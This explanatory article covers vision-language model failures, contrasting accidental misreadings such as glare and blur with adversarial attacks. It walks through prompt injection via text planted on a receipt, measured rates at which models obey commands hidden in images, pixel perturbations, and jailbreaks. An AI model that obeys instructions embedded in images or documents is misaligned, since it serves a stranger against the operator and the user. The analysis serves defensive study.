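# Accidental errors and adversarial attacks in vision-language models

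## How a vision-language model reads an image, and two ways it goes wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and returns text, a label or an action. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts, copy figures from scanned forms and operate software from screenshots. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all accept images, and all misread some of them. Often the image is hard to read because of blur, poor light or small print, and the wrong answer is an accidental error, meaning that nobody prepared the input to make the model fail. Sometimes a person crafts or chooses the input to make the model fail, which is an adversarial attack.

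An accidental error and an adversarial attack can produce the same wrong output. For example, an employee photographs a receipt for 18.00, a VLM extracts the total, and expense software pays the claim without a human check. If the model returns 78.00, the company overpays by 60.00, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

### From photograph to number

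Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a modern VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them. Vendors publish little about how their commercial models implement these parts. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), for instance, describes Gemini's architecture as undisclosed. Most of the detail available to outsiders comes from open models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

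The photograph first changes size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the exact rule for one model family. The developer sets a cap, $N_{\max}$, on how many visual tokens the image may become. (A token is the unit in which a language model takes its input; in text it is a word or a piece of one.) Each visual token will stand for a square of 48 by 48 pixels, so the software multiplies both sides of an image of height $H$ and width $W$ by

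$$f=\sqrt{\frac{N_{\max}\cdot 48^2}{H\cdot W}}$$

and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48. A phone photo of 4000 by 3000 pixels shrinks to 912 by 672 under a cap of 280 tokens, and to 1824 by 1344 under a cap of 1,120. Suppose the digits of the total stand 40 pixels tall in the original. They arrive 9 pixels tall in the smaller version and 18 in the larger. The older open model LLaVA-1.5 pads every image to a square and shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). That would leave the same digits between three and four pixels tall.

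Commercial services do this too, each by its own rule. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) works out what several of them do to a photo of that size. Newer Claude models receive it at 2212 by 1659 pixels. The two OpenAI models in the study receive it whole by default, and at 1824 by 1368 on another setting. Vohra and Xu also tested the models on random five-character codes printed on plain gray backgrounds, and measured the letter height at which a model read half the codes correctly. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, that height was 4.2 pixels on a background 1024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels on one 8000 pixels wide, so the same print can become unreadable just because the image around it is larger.

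Next the software cuts the resized image into patches, usually 16 pixels square. The 912-by-672 version of the receipt yields 57 columns and 42 rows, or 2,394 patches. Each patch is a block of color values, which the model turns into an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) that later layers can work on. A digit 9 pixels tall may fit inside one patch or straddle two.

The patch vectors then go through the vision encoder, which in most current models is a vision transformer. Each of its layers updates every patch's vector with information from all the others, weighted by what the model learned in training to treat as relevant. After 16 or 27 layers, depending on the size of the model, Gemma 4 averages each block of three by three patches into one vector, which leaves 266 vectors for the receipt. Each covers a region about 210 pixels square in the original photo, enough to hold "18.00".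 To tell a 7 from a 1, the model needs the bar that separates them to still make a small difference in one or a few of those vectors.

In Google DeepMind's own tests, lowering the cap from 1,120 visual tokens to 280 barely changed the largest Gemma 4 model's score on MMMU Pro, a set of questions from many academic disciplines, which fell from 76.9 to 75.8. But its score on questions about infographics fell from 92.0 to 82.8, and its error on converting document pages rose from 0.131 to 0.201. On the same document task, the error of a mid-sized model in the same family rose much more, from 0.164 to 0.408. A receipt is more like a document page than an exam question, so an operator who lowers the cap to save money loses accuracy where this application most needs it.

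A language model represents each text token as a vector of fixed length, so a small network called the projection converts the encoder's visual vectors to that length. In Qwen3-VL, this network has two layers and also merges each two-by-two group of visual features into a single token, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The first stage of Qwen3-VL's training adjusts only this network, using about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures, text-recognition data and similar material. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, counted parameters in four open models and found that the vision encoder made up between 1.6% and 18% of the total, with the language model making up nearly all the rest.

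Some designs skip parts of this process. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate vision encoder and passes raw image patches through one large matrix multiplication. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that turns an image into codes from a fixed list and adds that list to the text vocabulary. Both models still place the image in the same sequence as the words.

From there the model produces text one token at a time. Write $v$ for the visual tokens, $q$ for all the text that came with the image, and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ for the answer. The model computes

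$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n\mid v,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},v,q).$$

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Gemma 4's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a single pick can determine whether someone pays 18.00 or 78.00. Both the image and the surrounding text influence that pick, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the chosen digit appears on the receipt.

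### Models that score instead of writing

Another widely used type of VLM writes nothing. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each produces one vector for its whole input. Training is contrastive: it pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To label a new picture, software embeds the picture and a list of candidate descriptions, then measures how nearly each description's vector $b$ points the same way as the image's vector $a$. The measure is cosine similarity,

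$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to see the arithmetic. If the photo's vector is (0.6, 0.8), "a receipt" is (0.8, 0.6) and "a boarding pass" is (1, 0), the similarities are 0.96 and 0.60, and the software files the photo as a receipt. A model of this type could sort uploads for the expense assistant. It could not return 18.00 unless someone had put "18.00" on the list.

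CLIP learned to recognize written words as a by-product of training on images with captions, as *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) notes. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) cites work in which CLIP's image encoder matched pictures of written words to photographs of the things they name. It also cites a study that found the word meanings and the image meanings were not shared, so the extent of the overlap is unsettled. Still, written words in an image change the image's vector, and many VLMs that generate text use encoders of this family to process images. Qwen3-VL's encoder, for example, began as SigLIP-2, a later relative of CLIP.

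### One stream, with no firm mark of who wrote what

The expense assistant's language model receives a single sequence containing the operator's instructions (extract the total, apply the travel policy), any note the employee typed, and the visual tokens from the receipt. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes this arrangement in Qwen3.5, which places visual tokens in the stream of language tokens and processes them all jointly. Special markers show where the system's turn, the user's turn and the model's own turn begin, so they identify the channel a message came through but not who wrote the words inside a photograph. A café printed the receipt and somebody else may have written on it, but all of its text is in the user's turn because the employee uploaded it.

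The markers also influence the model less than they appear to. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which role it was attributing a text to. The training texts were identical apart from their role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When the researchers ran them on a conversation about gardening, the results depended more on the style of the text than on its markers. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers labeled the entire conversation as user text. These tests used only text, and the gardening conversation is a single case study on one open model, though the paper reports similar patterns in others.

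Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can fully repair this. The word "pay" has the same embedding whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can reach in guessing the origin of an internal vector is

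$$P_e^\star=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}\bigr),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time. The weak point is in the deeper layers, where each vector also reflects its position and context. There the authors assume that the distributions overlap; they do not prove it. Nor does their theorem cover systems in which something outside the model, such as a fixed payment rule, makes the final decision.

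Visual tokens reach the language model by their own route, and commands are less likely to work as instructions when they appear in images than in text. The size of the difference varies greatly with the model and the command. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in 191 documents and gave six models each document either as text or as page images. When the command was to add a marker to the answer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed it 94% of the time in text and 47% in images. When the command was to replace the answer with a set phrase, Qwen3-VL-8B followed it 99% of the time in text and 78% in images. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed none of the commands in images and few in text. Poor legibility does not explain the difference, since models could often transcribe a command that they had not carried out.

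Developers try to train models to separate instructions from data. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives images and quoted text no authority by default, so a model should use them as information and ignore any instructions they contain. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its production models do not yet fully meet the spec. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases, where programmers can make it impossible for the engine to run a customer's data as a command. He argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard because they only predict the next token. He gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it.

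### Three receipts for 18.00

In the glare case, an honest employee photographs the receipt under a ceiling lamp. A reflection crosses the first digit, the model returns 78.00, and the company pays that amount.

In the altered-image case, the claimant changes the photo before uploading it to make the model return 78.00. The claimant might draw a bar onto the 1 or adjust scattered pixels too slightly for a person to notice. As in the glare case, the company's records show one claim, one photograph and the figure 78.00.

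In the planted-instruction case, the employee making the claim is honest. Someone else who handled the receipt, or who controls what the till prints at the bottom of it, has added a line addressed to whatever software will process it. The employee photographs that line with the rest of the receipt. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the model processes, meant to make it act against its intended use. The model may read the total correctly as 18.00 and still approve a different amount, so this failure can happen without any misreading.

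When an operator discovers the overpayment, the right next step depends on what caused it. If the cause was glare, asking for a new photo will probably fix it. A dishonest claimant will respond with another altered picture, and an honest claimant with a doctored receipt will unknowingly send the instruction again. To choose a response, the operator needs to know what the paper receipt says, whether the uploaded file is what the camera recorded, who changed it if not, and whether any words on the receipt steered the model, but the model's output includes none of this information.

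An operator can work out some of the missing information, such as how large the digits were when they reached the model, because the resizing rules that Vohra and Xu compiled correctly predicted the token count of every eye-exam image that the services accepted. The model's stated confidence is less useful, and its usefulness varies by vendor. On questions where a model failed with the full photo but succeeded once the photo was cut into tiles, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43% and 48% of the time, and the two Claude models did so 5% and 9% of the time. Even a well-calibrated confidence score would indicate only how legible the digit was. Proof that the file had been edited would not prove an attack either, because an employee might brighten a dim photo to make the total easier to read.

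## What makes a failure an accident or an attack

If an employee brightens a photo in good faith and the model misreads it, neither "accident" nor "attack" describes the failure well, because the edit was deliberate but not malicious. Engineers faced this problem long before VLMs existed. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues treated deliberateness and malice as separate properties in their classification of computer system faults, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*.

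### Mistakes, bad decisions and malice

The classification distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech mixes up, and treats accidents and attacks as faults. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is whatever someone judges to have caused the error. When the expense assistant pays 78.00, the payment is the failure, the wrong digit inside the software is the error and the glare on the photo is the fault. Machine-learning researchers use "error" for a wrong output, which in this vocabulary is a failure.

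Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way distinctions and consider 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. A fault is malicious if a person introduced it to harm the system. Other human-made faults are either mistakes, where the person did not realize they were doing the thing that caused trouble, or bad decisions, where the person meant to do it but misjudged the result. Photographing a receipt under a ceiling lamp without noticing the reflection is a mistake. Brightening the photo until a digit washes out is a bad decision, and so is lowering the cap on visual tokens to save money and losing the small print. The classification also separates accidents from incompetence, because some very harmful mistakes come from people who lack the skill for the job. Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide between the two.

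An outside fault usually does harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the outside fault in. The authors note that an intrusion closely resembles a physical disturbance that gets in because the hardware lacks shielding. The expense assistant has such a vulnerability if its model gives a definite reading of a digit it can barely resolve. Either a reflection or a forged pen stroke can trigger the vulnerability, and the operator can repair it without knowing which one did.

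The scheme has trouble classifying red teams, which are groups that attack a system, with its owner's agreement, to find weaknesses. Their members act deliberately and without malice, but they have not made a bad decision. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if somebody could have, intentional if a person caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if the person wanted a harmful effect. The intentional category fits red teams. Under these definitions, the glare case looks more like negligence by the operator, since anyone who accepts phone photos can foresee reflections.

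Scott and Yampolskiy admit that some of their gradings are subjective, and their examples show this. People used fake pictures of pizza to get points from a Domino's Pizza app, which Scott and Yampolskiy grade as malicious. They grade the case of the artist Tom White as accidental, even though he specializes in abstract pictures that social media filters flag as nudity and presumably knows what the filters will do.

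### Definitions written for machine learning

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, divides failures into intentional and unintentional. An intentional failure is caused by "an active adversary attempting to subvert the system to attain ...", such as forcing a wrong classification, inferring private training data or stealing the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, "an ML system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The glare case fits neither definition, because no adversary caused the glare and 78.00 is not a correct reading in any ordinary sense. Siva Kumar and colleagues clearly mean to include such cases, though, because their list of unintended failures includes common corruptions such as noise, tilting and zooming.

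They also judge that in seven of eleven intentional failures, the attacker does not violate the traditional technological notion of access or authorization. For example, someone who adds misleading noise to an image prepares it offline and submits it as a legitimate user would. An attack on a model therefore need not involve a break-in, and an access log will often show nothing wrong.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It excludes accidents by leaving out flaws that cause failures without adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. It describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. These are the main parts of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows, can change and has the resources to try.

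The claimant who draws a bar onto the 1 has what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, the ability to submit inputs to the model. The claimant's goal is an integrity violation, which is output that serves the attacker's aim instead of the system's. The person who prints a command at the foot of the receipt has the same goal but may never use the expense software. That person has resource control, the ability to change material that the model will take in later. Other attackers of generative models control training data or the model itself. Some attackers want to disrupt the service or extract private information. Others want to get around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used, which Vassilev and colleagues call misuse enablement. Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges from complete, for white-box attackers, to little or none, for black-box attackers.

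The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), gives more recent definitions. The two standards bodies released it for comment in May and may still change it. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation [change] compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behavior. This definition mentions no attacker, so a coffee stain that turns a 1 into a 7 would meet it. The draft defines an attack as an attempt, successful or not, to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorization. The stain is not an attack because nobody was attempting any of these things.

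The draft is not consistent about this. In the statement of scope, CEN-CENELEC describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, which makes the designer's intent relevant again. A note under the definition allows for attackers who select an example instead of crafting one, but an unaltered photo of an unusual scene arguably falls outside the definition because it contains no small perturbation. Cybersecurity, in a definition taken from the EU's AI Act, means resilience against "malicious third parties", and it is unclear whether the system's own user can be one. The word "incident" covers any event that compromises a system's integrity, which means its accuracy and completeness. Read literally, this could include an error caused by a ceiling lamp.

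### Photographs chosen because a model fails on them

ImageNet-A is hard to classify under any of these definitions. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers have long used to train and test image classifiers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A as a harder test made of real, unaltered pictures. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, avoiding those that are easy to confuse, so that a wrong answer would be egregious. Then they downloaded photos for these categories from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

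The researchers first filtered the photos using two versions of ResNet-50, a standard classifier. They ran both on ten crops of every photo and discarded the photo if either version got any crop right or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. To keep the mistakes varied, they let each particular confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, appear at most 15 times on the resulting shortlist. Graduate students who had memorized the categories then picked out clear pictures that showed only one of them. For dragonflies, the classifiers cut 81,413 photos to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions cut those to 1,452, and the students kept 80. The full set has 7,500 images. The researchers estimate that people label about 90% of them correctly, but even classifiers that weren't used in the filtering do badly on them.

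No one altered the ImageNet-A photos, and the people who took them presumably did not have ResNet-50 in mind. But the researchers set the 15% limit so that the mistakes would resemble those caused by an untargeted attack, in which the attacker aims for any wrong answer. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Vagueness* that the literature commonly divides robustness into resistance to intentional, precisely constructed manipulation and resistance to changes that arise spontaneously. ImageNet-A photos fit neither category, because nobody constructed them but the researchers deliberately selected them for the test.

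Siva Kumar and colleagues list natural adversarial examples among the unintended failures. For that entry they cite *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), who take almost the opposite view. Gilmer and colleagues hold that an image becomes an adversarial example because an adversary supplied it, and they describe as attackers people who search for ordinary pictures that fool a model.

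### Intent, selection and permission

Most of this disagreement disappears if one asks separately whether anyone intended the failure, whether anyone optimized or selected the input to cause it, and whether the person who supplied the input had permission to do so. Permission depends on the operator's rules rather than on technical access, so a dishonest claimant with a valid login still has no permission to submit altered receipts. The answers apply to a single submission of an image and may differ if the same file is submitted on another day.

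| Case | Did anyone intend the failure? | Did anyone craft or select the input to cause it? | Did the supplier have permission? | Accident or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A photo in a test | Yes, in order to study it | Selected, using ResNet-50 | Yes | Attack method in an authorized test |
| The same photo, uploaded by a hiker | No | No | Yes | Accident |
| Red team's test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Authorized attack |
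| User jailbreaking their own session | Yes | Crafted | To use the service, but not in this way | Attack |
| Road-sign T-shirt worn as a joke | No | No | Needed none | Accident |
| Watermark read as a command | No | No | Yes | Accident |
| Glare photo, first claim | No | No | Yes | Accident |
| Glare photo, resubmitted because it paid out | Yes | Selected | No | Attack |

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its provider has forbidden. A red team may type the same words, and the only difference is that the red team has permission. The jailbreaking user may be pleased with the result, so "failure" here has to mean a breach of the provider's rules. The phrase "third parties" in the European draft fits this case badly because a jailbreak need not involve anyone besides the user and the provider.

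The joke sign is a shirt with a speed limit printed on it. Gilmer and colleagues found many vendors of such shirts and note that a self-driving car has to cope with pedestrians who wear them. Someone who wears the shirt to amuse other people does not intend to fool a car. If the wearer walks along the curb to see whether cars slow down, both intent and selection are present, although the shirt is the same. A person can also intend a failure without wanting to cause harm. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had posted after fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a photo shows a hot dog, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

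Suppose a café's till prints a faint watermark, "VOID, DO NOT PROCESS", across every customer copy, and the expense assistant obeys it and rejects the claim. The café wanted to stop people from reusing copies and had never heard of the assistant. The failure happens because the assistant receives data and instructions through the same channel, which Vassilev and colleagues blame for many attacks on language models. But prompt injection requires an attacker, and there is none here, so the watermark is only misleading text.

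Several people sometimes contribute to one input, so we have to consider the intent and permission of everyone who shaped what the model saw. In the planted-instruction case, the employee who uploaded the file has permission and doesn't intend the failure. The stranger who planted the instruction does intend it, and lacks permission. If we considered only the employee, we would misclassify the attack as an accident.

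### How realistic the attackers in research are

Even when an attack is deliberate on paper, it may match nobody who would want to carry it out. Gilmer and colleagues made this criticism of research on defenses against small perturbations. They found that well over fifty papers shared one set of rules. The attacker receives a random image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for the most damaging change $\delta$:

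$$\delta_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;L(x+\delta,\,y).$$

Here the loss $L$ measures how badly the model does on the changed image, $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ limits that size. Many papers justify the limit by assuming that the attacker must escape human notice. But $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ is a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

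"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no real product whose attacker would have to make changes nobody could see. People who stream a boxing match illegally must keep it watchable, but their viewers will tolerate cropping. Spammers can compose an image from scratch as long as the advertisement gets through. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning.

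Gilmer and colleagues are skeptical about altering a bank check so that a machine reads a larger amount, because a teller who compares the picture with the transaction will reverse it. That objection doesn't apply to an expense assistant that pays without human review. A claimant can get the money with a crude alteration, and has a reason to prefer a subtle one only if an auditor might open the file later. Gilmer and colleagues write that a less visible change can give an attacker deniability or more time before discovery, but that an attacker who cannot manage one may still succeed with a more visible change.

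An attack doesn't require altering an image. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits ordinary images and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Suppose that each ordinary receipt photo independently has a 1% chance of producing an overpayment. The probability of getting at least one overpayment from $n$ photos is $1-0.99^n$, which is about 39% for fifty photos. Resubmitting a photo that worked takes even less luck. Many of the defenses reviewed in the paper increase errors on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

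A small experiment tested a leading defense for recognizing handwritten digits, which had so far survived attacks under the standard rules. When the attacker could change background pixels freely as long as the digit stayed readable, the defense failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at random also defeated it, after a median of six tries.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of its argument, and the paper includes his objections. He argues that the volume of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them from one model to another. A simple method can find an error almost every time even if the errors it finds are a tiny share of all possible images. He thinks how much ordinary accuracy to give up for resistance to attacks should depend on how often attackers appear in actual use. In one comparison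 reproduced in the paper, a hardened model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow also defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may have security uses later.

Vassilev and colleagues give another reason to study unrealistically strong attackers. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but they show how a system and its defenses perform in the worst case. Their record of real attacks, though, mostly supports the critics. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred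 images rather than using optimization. However, this record includes only attempts that somebody noticed, and well-made subtle perturbations are the least likely to be noticed. It therefore supports testing crude attacks first but gives little reason to test only those.

### Which decisions depend on which answer

A measured error rate predicts how often a model will fail in ordinary use only if the test images were chosen without regard to whether a model fails on them. This is true whether a researcher or a fraudster chose the images. The first filter for ImageNet-A removed 89% of the dragonfly photos because a classifier recognized them or came too close to doing so. Accuracy on the remaining photos can show that a weakness exists, but not how often a hiker photographing dragonflies will encounter it.

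Intent mostly determines whether to expect a failure again and in what form. Glare will recur about as often as employees photograph receipts under lamps. Dishonest claimants adapt, so last month's rate of altered photos is a poor guide to next month's. An operator who suspects an attack needs a threat model and tests by people who know the defense and try to beat it.

How to respond to the person who caused a failure depends on both intent and permission. The red team and the fraudster both meant the model to fail, but only the red team had the owner's agreement. The employee who brightened the photo had permission and didn't mean to cause a failure, so that employee needs better instructions, not an investigation. For bug reports, the operator has to settle permission in advance, because a researcher who finds a weakness by attacking a live system acts just as a criminal would until they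 report it.

An operator can often repair the model without knowing whether a failure was an accident or an attack. A change that stops the assistant from obeying text on a receipt will fix the failure caused by the café's watermark and may also block a planted command, although a stranger who planted one can reword it. Malice also doesn't determine which repair should come first. Scott and Yampolskiy grade the consequences of a failure separately from the intent behind it, and an operator should do the same, because a watermark that blocks every claim from a chain of cafés can cost more than one forged receipt.

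## How ordinary images and questions cause mistakes

A model can recognize what an ordinary photograph shows and still answer a question about it incorrectly. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions such as where a pictured insect lives. They first dropped every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image. For the rest, they tested recognition by asking whether the picture showed the right species, and then whether it showed each of three wrong ones. One model answered yes when asked whether a photo showed a pale tussock moth, but answered that the moth lives on the East Coast of North America. The species is native to Europe and Asia.

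In 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals, depending on the model, the model recognized the species but still answered wrongly after the species name was added to the question. In another 13% to 21%, adding the name corrected the answer. The model failed the recognition test in 6% to 26% of cases. The photos were clear, so better image quality would not have helped. These categories are rough because a model might pass the recognition test with only a vague identification of the species.

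### Detail that never reaches the model

No model can read a digit that glare has hidden from the camera. Blur, compression and resizing remove detail more gradually. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured the effect by altering test images in 49 ways, 42 of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. It tested eleven open models and averaged its main results over nine. One of its two question sets, a sample of 869 questions from the benchmark MMBench, depends heavily on the images. Removing them lowered accuracy by 46.7 points.

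How bad an image looked to a person was a poor guide to how much it lowered the models' scores. Strong darkening lowered MMBench scores by 1.6 points. Mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as if it were taken through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1 points, more than stronger glass blur did. Resampling, in which software recalculates the pixels for a new image size, caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90% of the questions correctly with clean images, 42% with no images and 60% under the alteration that lowered its score most, so that alteration removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit of having images.

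Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way a vision encoder cuts an image into patches. Darkening leaves neighboring pixels in the same arrangement, while glass blur and stretching rearrange them within and between patches. They did not test this explanation directly. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding that CLIP encoders' vectors for different kinds of image move closer together as corruption gets worse. That leaves a model with less information to tell a 7 from a 1.

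Most mild image alterations barely reduce accuracy. In about 65% to 90% of the mild settings, depending on the model, accuracy on MMBench fell by no more than one point. Of the 49 alterations tested, the closest to a spot of glare are changes in brightness and masks that hide part of the picture, so the results are weak evidence of how often glare from a ceiling lamp would make a model misread a receipt.

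Models could avoid some mistakes caused by lost detail by asking for a better photo. However, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which VLMs rarely flagged degraded medical images, even when prompted to, and went on to offer a diagnosis. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues also damaged clear pictures step by step until a model stopped recognizing the subject. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to distinguish these failures from cases where the model had not recognized the subject even in a clear picture. The classifier scored 97 out of 100 on a standard detection measure, while the model's confidence in its answer scored 33, barely above the 31 expected from random guessing. The result is promising for a warning system, but the classifier may have learned to detect the damage itself rather than the failures it caused, because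 only the first group of pictures was artificially damaged.

### Unfamiliar cameras, layouts and settings

A picture can keep all its detail and still be hard for a model because it differs from the pictures the model was trained on. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Flipping an image top to bottom loses no information, since flipping it again restores every pixel, but it lowered the MMBench scores of the nine models in *VLM-RobustBench* by an average of 10.3 points. Inverting the colors, which is also reversible, lowered them by 10.1. Converting the images to gray discards information but lowered scores by only 3.2. Some of the drop from flipping and inverting may not be error, because these changes alter the right answers to questions about which object is on top or what color it is.

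An expense assistant may well receive photos from a new phone camera or a supplier's redesigned invoice. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites work by Ramos and colleagues showing that visual features carry traces of how a camera captured an image and how software processed it. These traces can affect a model's predictions more than the image's content does. An operator who tested the assistant only on flatbed scans would therefore have little reason to expect the same accuracy on phone photos.

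Robotics offers some direct evidence about new settings, but it is hard to interpret. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) showed models recordings of a real robot arm failing at kitchen tasks and asked what had gone wrong. Two of the models had extra training on robot failures, but not on these recordings. Another language model scored how well each model's answers agreed with expert explanations. The two specialized models scored 0.465 and 0.133, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.550. The researchers also saw the specialized models hallucinate, which in a VLM means describing something the image does not show. They blame narrow training. However, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from the new setting, because it does not include the specialized models' scores on familiar recordings and Gemini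 may be the stronger model.

### The usual answer instead of the visible one

Models also learn in training what familiar things normally look like, and they can answer from this knowledge even when a picture clearly shows something different. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to game boards, among other changes, and asked five models to count. The models were right every time on the original images, but their mean accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%. On the altered images, 75.7% of their answers matched the usual count or another answer the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

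The 17% average overstates the models' accuracy, because one of the seven groups of images consists of optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, and guessing gets half of those right. The average over the other six groups is about 11%, and for animal legs it is 2%.

The models' vision encoders captured the information needed to count the legs, but the models failed to use it later. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' output got the leg counts right 95% of the time. Showing the images at three different sizes made little difference to the models' accuracy. Removing the background raised it to 38%, which suggests that a familiar scene helps trigger the familiar answer.

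Those five models date from 2025, but *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including newer ones, on 554 pairs of images. Each pair has a normal picture, such as a rabbit with two ears, and a version in which an image generator has changed one count. *CounterCount* uses mostly small counts so that general difficulty with counting would not explain the errors. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their errors on the altered pictures they gave the usual count. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, but these figures come from a majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes.

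Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6%. Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were the newest closed models in the study, and the researchers ran both with reasoning turned off. The study shows that the weakness persisted well into 2026. Both companies have released stronger models since, so it does not show how much the best current models still have it.

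The models made more mistakes with missing parts than with extra ones. When the researchers removed a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, the models still gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers added one. This is a problem for inspection work, which often involves checking for missing parts.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the name in the prompt was not responsible. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images might show unrealistic counts. Letting four of the open models reason before answering added 3.8 points. Two models also gave the relevant image regions less weight when they answered wrongly, and increasing that weight in the 14 open models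 raised accuracy by 3.3 points. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that prompts pointing to specific areas of the image can remove the bias in two other open models. The larger *CounterCount* tests suggest that such prompts will help somewhat but are not a reliable cure.

### Words in the picture

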